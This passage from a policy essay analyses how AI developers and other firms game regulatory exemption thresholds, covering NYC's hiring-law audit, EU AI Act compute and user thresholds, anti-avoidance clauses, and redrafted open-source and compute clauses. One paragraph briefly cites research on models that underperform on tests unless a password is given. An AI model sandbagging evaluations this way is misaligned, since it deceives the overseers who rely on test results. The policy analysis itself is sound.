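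Later evidence suggests that non-compliance is a large part of the explanation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", in part because the department handled complaints badly and carried out inaccurate reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

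Those 17 instances are potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. The gap between 17 and one is better evidence about the department's enforcement than about employers' compliance. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. An employer could avoid the law by staying silent, at the risk of a $500 fine if someone noticed.

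The EU's version should be easier to check in one respect. A vendor that uses Article 6(3) has to register, so officials will have a list of systems whose providers consider them low-risk, which New York never had. They can compare a vendor's entry with its advertising. The list will still omit vendors that deny their product has a listed use. In the EU the vendor makes the decision, whereas in New York each employer does, so EU officials will have fewer decisions to examine. But a wrong decision by a vendor can affect applicants to every employer that bought the software.

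## Designing exemptions that are hard to game

New York City's officials could not tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the hiring law, because an employer could claim the exemption without saying so. Legislators can close that loophole and many others that firms have used, but most of the fixes make a law harder to predict or give honest firms more work.

### Duties that rise in steps

A developer has the strongest reason to stay below a threshold when all the duties begin there. Legislators can weaken that reason by spreading the duties along the scale, so that crossing any one point adds few of them. When Pakistan replaced the jumps in its income tax with gradual increases, the bunching disappeared. California and New York have spread their duties a little by reserving the safety framework for developers with revenue above $500 million. Arnold and Bernardo recommend such tiers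 because legislators often argue over where to put a threshold when they could lighten the duties of one group instead.

Raising duties in a few steps helps less than raising them smoothly. In the worked example with a compliance bill of $10 million and k at $400 million, developers held back if their ideal compute was up to 25% above the threshold. Suppose the law divided that bill into four steps of $2.5 million, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The range in which developers hold back depends on the square root of the cost, so above each step it would shrink by half, to about 12%. But there would be four such ranges, so if developers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, twice as many would hold back, each by about half as much. Each would escape only a quarter of the duties, so the total escaped would fall by half.

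Some duties, such as notifying the European Commission, are all-or-nothing, but the amount of testing, the frequency of reports and the strength of security can all grow with the model. Increasing duties in small steps also requires more supervision, since officials must know where each developer is on the scale.

### Numbers that are expensive to move

Nvidia slowed the links on its chips because its customers could accept slower links, and Japanese carmakers could add 10 kg to a car cheaply. A threshold is harder to game if a firm can get below it only by giving up something it wants, such as customers.

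In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. One of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), proposes counting a model's users. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider reach when it designates a model, and requires it to presume a high impact on the market once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

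Under the proposal, companies that serve many users would report each month how many people had sent each model more than a set number of requests. Large firms hosting someone else's model would also have to report, so the developer would not be the only source of the figures, as Telegram was for its own user numbers. Röttger and colleagues reject public indicators such as downloads and social media mentions because they are poor measures of use and some are easy to inflate. They also reject surveys, because few people know which version of a model they are using.

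Because the count applies to a specific model, a developer could divide its users among several versions, or replace the model every few months, to keep each one below the threshold. Counting users across all versions from the same main training run would remove much of this advantage.

Counting users also brings more models under the law. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, which can influence society when millions of people use the same model, even a weak one. They warn that including such models would burden more providers and could distract from the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced ones.

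Legislators could base exemptions directly on a model's capability. An early draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. An equally capable model trained with less compute would still have been covered, but the final bill dropped this provision. Developers can also cheat on capability tests. Yew and colleagues describe "benchmark shopping", in which a company publishes only the results that make its model look ordinary, and cite research in which a model scores badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. They compare this with Volkswagen's software for passing emissions tests.

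Officials could reduce both problems by choosing the tests and running them themselves. However, capability tests give developers less certainty than compute thresholds, because a developer can estimate its compute before training but learns its test scores afterwards. Arnold and Bernardo therefore suggest using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also recommends complementary criteria, though Cohere develops relatively small models and would benefit from rules that don't rely on compute alone.

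Requiring a model to exceed both thresholds would have the same weakness as California's combination of compute and revenue, because a developer could avoid the rules by staying below either one.

### Adding up companies, versions and months

Counting affiliates together makes it pointless to split a company to qualify for an exemption. Legislators can also count successive versions of a model together and combine revenue from adjacent periods.

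*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, recommends counting compute by default and excluding it only under clear criteria. A developer that measures compute from its chips gets one total for all the work the chips did, and can't easily tell which operations belonged to an excluded technique. Each exclusion therefore makes the total harder to check. Partly for this reason, the study advises against excluding safety training, which Casper and colleagues want to exempt. Safety training often makes a model more capable, so a developer could label ordinary training as safety training.

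Erben and colleagues are more lenient about merged models. They would count only the compute used to train the largest one, because merging mostly brings together abilities the models already had. Ten merged models trained with 10^25 operations each would therefore count as 10^25 operations, not 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute under this rule by merging one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence of this, and would let regulators switch to the sum if it happened.

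Gaming through timing is easier to prevent. California uses a developer's revenue for the previous calendar year, so a developer can stay exempt by signing December's contracts in January. Britain's VAT rule uses any twelve-month period. Under that test, a growing developer that moved $54 million of sales from December to January would cross the threshold in January, so the move would extend its exemption by a month instead of a year.

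Legislators can also make it slow to leave a regulated category. Röttger and colleagues propose that a company above their user threshold keep reporting until it can show that it has fallen below. France's five-year rule does the opposite, letting a firm restart the count by dipping below 50 employees for a year. The proposal would stop companies from hovering around a threshold, but some that have really shrunk would stay under the law longer than necessary.

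### Clauses against avoidance devices

American merger law has a general clause for arrangements that its drafters could not foresee. Section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), requires officials to disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid reporting a merger, and to apply the law to the substance of the transaction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers whether the companies had other reasons for the structure, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*.

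In 2016 Toshiba urgently needed cash and agreed to sell its medical equipment business to Canon for about $6.1 billion. A merger review would have delayed the money, so Toshiba sold the voting shares to a newly created company for less than $1,000, while Canon paid the full price for an option on them. American officials treated this as a device for avoiding the merger filing, and the FTC pointed out that it made no difference whether such a device removes the filing or only delays it. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in penalties, together less than 0.1% of the sale price. Toshiba may well have considered the penalty worth paying to get the money in time.

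The clause also makes it harder for lawyers to give firm answers. A company about to be sold can first pay its owners a large dividend, which lowers its price and may bring the deal below the filing threshold. FTC staff advised in 2003 that such dividends never counted as avoidance devices, but withdrew that advice in the FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices*. A fixed exception to an anti-avoidance clause soon becomes a way around it, so officials who want the clause to work have to leave some honest companies unsure whether it applies to their deals.

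An anti-avoidance clause also can't fix a definition that is too narrow, as Nvidia's deal with Groq may show. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) recounts that two US senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, suggested in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia that it might have broken the rule by licensing Groq's technology and hiring its key staff without a filing. But even if officials disregard the deal's form, they may find that Nvidia got only employees and a non-exclusive licence. American filing rules don't usually treat either as an acquisition, so there might still be nothing to report. By contrast, Britain's broader definition of a merger covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

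Tax law offers better evidence on whether such clauses deter gaming. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a lawful arrangement that abuses the tax code. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016) advises aiming the rule at blatant, artificial or contrived arrangements, and warns that it is hard to draft because people mean different things by "tax avoidance".

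China introduced its general anti-avoidance rule in January 2008. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found that they avoided less tax afterwards. However, China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% on the same day, which also made avoidance less rewarding. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, have a stronger design because they studied many countries that adopted or strengthened such rules in different years. A single reform or recession is therefore less likely to explain the significant decrease they found in avoidance by companies. A government that adopts such a rule may also hire more auditors, which could explain part of the decrease.

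The EU's AI Act has no general anti-avoidance clause like those in tax law, although a provider that deliberately misclassifies a high-risk system can be fined. Such a clause would suit two companies that divide one training run by contract, because the contract has little purpose other than avoiding the rules. It should not cover a developer that stops at 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP, which has simply trained a smaller model. An investor that buys 24% of a start-up instead of 30% is harder to judge, because it could always name another reason. Tax authorities resolve such cases with large staffs and many years of court decisions, which AI regulators lack.

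### The power to designate

A regulator that can designate models below a threshold doesn't need to prove why a developer stayed below it. Erben and colleagues argue that this power makes a perfect threshold unnecessary, since the Commission can use its own assessment to classify the models that the compute test misses.

The threat of designation has to be fairly credible to change a developer's plans. In the worked example, a company that wants to train at 1.2 times the threshold loses $6.6 million by stopping just below it and saves $10 million in compliance costs. If the Commission designated more than about a third of the models just below the threshold, stopping there would no longer pay on average. A company that wants to train at only 1.1 times the threshold loses $1.8 million by stopping, so the Commission would have to designate more than four-fifths of those models.

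The AI Office is unlikely to manage either at its present size. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety had asked for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also noted that nobody in the Office was assigned to follow the latest AI developments, which is the most useful job for finding models to designate.

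Officials also need a way to find models whose developers don't notify them. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, keeping a list of large computing clusters and their owners, and protecting employees who report violations. Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of compute, much as banks check their customers, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials require this. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, arguing that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

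Designation makes planning harder for developers and, like case-by-case licences for chip exports, gives them a reason to lobby the officials who decide.

### Updating the threshold on a schedule

The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be in the top class. Epoch AI's list of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold already included 12 developers in mid-2025. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above the threshold, for dates up to August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. The code's drafters urged the Commission to raise the threshold or to let developers contest their classification quickly.

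Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This should also reduce gaming, because the developers of those models lose the most by training something smaller. But the new threshold would match those of California, New York and South Korea, so a developer could avoid several sets of duties by staying below one number. If that doubled the savings in the worked example to $20 million, developers would stay below the threshold when their ideal compute was up to 37% above it, instead of 25%.

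An automatic rule could replace the reviews, for example by always setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that if officials reset such a threshold every three months, it would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep growing.

If an exemption threshold rises in proportion to frontier training compute, a developer could game it by delaying a model's release. If frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a model at 1.2 times the threshold would become exempt after about six weeks, and one at twice the threshold after about five and a half months. Legislators can prevent this by fixing each model's threshold on the day its main training run starts.

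Erben and colleagues also warn that companies could try to move the threshold by choosing which training runs to disclose. The largest run known to Epoch AI took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. A laboratory that announced a run of 10^27 would raise the threshold to 10^26 and exempt any of its own models that fell between the old and new thresholds. If it kept its largest run secret instead, the threshold would stay lower and more of its smaller competitors would remain subject to the law. Basing the threshold on the trend across many models would limit any one company's influence.

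Reviews by officials are harder to manipulate this way, but companies can still time training runs around a known review date or reveal capabilities just before the decision. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously, although this makes the threshold less predictable for developers. They suggest that the body publish its expected future thresholds, since a large training run takes two to six months.

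It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower a compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model needs less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators' limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with older models are reasons to raise it. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that limits what officials may do, for instance by letting them extend the law only to the most advanced models or to those that materially increase a named risk. The clause would also make it harder for companies to argue for an update that served only themselves.

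### Conditions that serve the exemption's purpose

Legislators exempted open-source models because they benefit the public, but the current conditions for the exemption don't ensure much benefit. Yew and colleagues describe companies that publish a model without the safety filters or watermarking tools a European business would need, or one so expensive to run that hardly anyone can use it. They suggest that technical standards specify which components a developer must release.

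Requiring developers to release more components makes it harder to claim the exemption without contributing anything, but the exemption saves only a few weeks of staff time. If meeting the conditions is a bigger burden than that, honest developers will write the required documents instead and publish less. A requirement to release training data, for example, could expose a developer to copyright claims and would probably leave the exemption to a few universities and public institutions. Legislators who want to require more would have to make the exemption more valuable.

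Arnold and Bernardo want any open-source exemption to be revisable. They consider current open models clearly beneficial, but future ones may not be. They also suggest regulators should have to meet a higher standard of evidence before restricting open models.

### Exemptions that a firm must claim

Under a claim-and-register rule, a firm is exempt only if it publicly claims the exemption and gives its evidence. A firm that makes no claim owes the full duties. If New York had required every employer that used a hiring tool but considered itself exempt to register a claim, officials could have separated the 373 employers without a published audit into those that claimed an exemption and those that didn't. The second group would still have included employers that used no tool, but officials could have focused on employers known to have bought one.

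Companies had to apply for China's high-tech tax break, but many applicants still relabelled some of their expenses as research. The EU similarly keeps a register of AI systems that providers consider low-risk.

Arnold and Bernardo list choices that determine how strict an exemption process is. The firm may confirm its own status, or need a certificate from an outside body or the regulator's approval. The exemption may be permanent or lapse after a time. Prior approval prevents more false claims than the other options, but a small office could take months to answer, delaying the developer's release. A public claim that takes effect immediately and lapses unless the firm renews it each year is cheaper, and competitors, journalists and former employees can check it at no cost to the regulator.

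Registration makes sense only for firms that would have substantial duties without the exemption. Requiring it of everyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face could become absurd.

### An open-source clause, redrafted

The following clause would replace the EU's current exemption for open-source general-purpose models. It combines conditions on the released components with a public claim.

1. A provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk need not write the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative if it publishes the model's weights, the code needed to run it, a description of its architecture and uses, its safety test results, and any safety filter it uses with the model in its own products.
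2. The provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share these components free of charge. The licence may require credit and the same terms for redistribution, and may prohibit only uses on a list that the Commission publishes.
3. The exemption covers only the version that people can download.
4. The provider must register its claim before release, with links to the licence and components, and renew it every year. An unregistered model is not exempt.
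5. A provider that corrects a mistake within 30 days of a warning keeps the exemption.

| Tactic | Result |
|---|---|
| A licence that excludes very large companies or Europeans, like Llama 4's | Not exempt |
| A long, vague list of prohibited uses, like Gemma 3's | Not exempt |
| Weights under Apache 2.0 and almost everything else private | Not exempt until the developer publishes the code, test results and filters; training data can stay private |
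| An open base model and a stronger paid version | Only the base model is exempt |
| A weak model released for the open-source label | Exempt, with no benefit for the developer's other models |
| A model too large for most people to run | Exempt |
| No public claim | Not exempt |

The redraft handles licences well because anyone can read a licence. It does little about models that are open but useless, and a minimum standard of usefulness would be hard to define and would exclude honest experiments. The Commission's list of prohibited uses would save lawyers from arguing over what counts as a narrow safety restriction, but agreeing on it would take time and it would soon need updating. Publishing a safety filter lets attackers study it, so a legislator who considered that risk too large could require developers to publish only a description.

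### A compute clause, redrafted

The compute clause has to deal with more tactics, so it is longer.

1. A model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds the threshold in force when its main training run began.
2. The total includes compute that the provider, its affiliates and its contract partners used, before or after release, to train the model, to generate its training data, or to train any unreleased model it learned from. Publishing the data does not remove it from the total.
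3. A provider that starts from another developer's weights must include the compute behind them if it adds more than a tenth.
4. The provider must estimate the total both from its chips and from the size of the model and its data, and use the higher figure.
5. A provider whose total exceeds half the threshold must send both estimates and its records to the AI Office before release.
6. The AI Office may designate a model below the threshold if it performs as well as models above it on tests that the Office chooses.
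7. The AI Office must disregard any arrangement whose only substantial purpose is to lower the total. Training a smaller model is not such an arrangement.

Erben and colleagues recommend the double estimate. They report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, so a model that is really at the threshold should measure above half of it by either method.

| Tactic | Result |
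|---|---|
| Stopping at 0.96 × 10^25 | Allowed, but the developer sends in its estimates and the Office can test the model |
| Choosing the lower of two honest estimates | Blocked |
| Publishing 2 × 10^24 operations' worth of synthetic data to bring a total of 1.2 × 10^25 down to the threshold | Blocked |
| Learning from a larger model kept in-house | Blocked |
| Learning from another company's released model | Possible, unless the Office designates the new model |
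| Dividing a run between two firms by contract | Blocked |
| An unrelated firm adding 2.9 × 10^24 to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 | Blocked, since the total is 1.19 × 10^25 |
| Using more compute to answer questions | Possible, unless the Office designates the model |
| Waiting for the threshold to rise | Blocked for a run that has begun |
| Hiding a run | Already illegal; the clause makes it no easier to detect |

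This clause would sometimes cover models it shouldn't. A small phone model trained on the outputs of a very large unreleased one would be classified as having systemic risk, and its developer would have to contest the classification. A company that adds a tenth to the compute used for someone else's model may not know the original figure, and would need the existing rule that allows estimates. The AI Office would also have more documents to read, though only from developers above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, would have been below that threshold.

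### The case for leaving simple lines alone

Arnold and Bernardo compare a threshold to a speed limit. Choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments set limits because drivers need to know how fast they may go. Today a developer can check the EU's threshold by multiplying three numbers, and most developers are so far above or below it that a 30% error makes no difference. Under the redraft, a start-up near half the threshold would need a lawyer to find out whether its cloud supplier was a contract partner and what counts as a substantial purpose.

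That extra work may achieve little, because leading developers' training compute soon grows past a fixed threshold anyway. Legislators would impose the new rules on every developer near the threshold to change the behaviour of a few.

Some gaming serves the law's purpose. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the duties usually produces a less capable one, and a company that publishes its synthetic data gives other researchers something useful. Gaming is defensible as long as the developer gives up some of what the law is concerned with, such as capability. It isn't defensible when a model learned nearly everything from a larger one, or makes up for less training by reasoning longer, because the compute counted under the law falls while the capability remains.

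That difference suggests where a more complex rule is justified. Stopping at 0.96 × 10^25 doesn't call for a new rule, but the exclusion for in-house parent models does, and the EU could remove that exclusion by changing one paragraph of the guidelines. A general anti-avoidance clause is harder to justify while only a few dozen companies train models near the threshold, since officials can question each of them directly. The filing at half the threshold adds the least burden of any part of the redraft, because developers of that size already track their compute carefully as one of their largest expenses. It would also mean the AI Office no longer depends on developers above the threshold to identify themselves.
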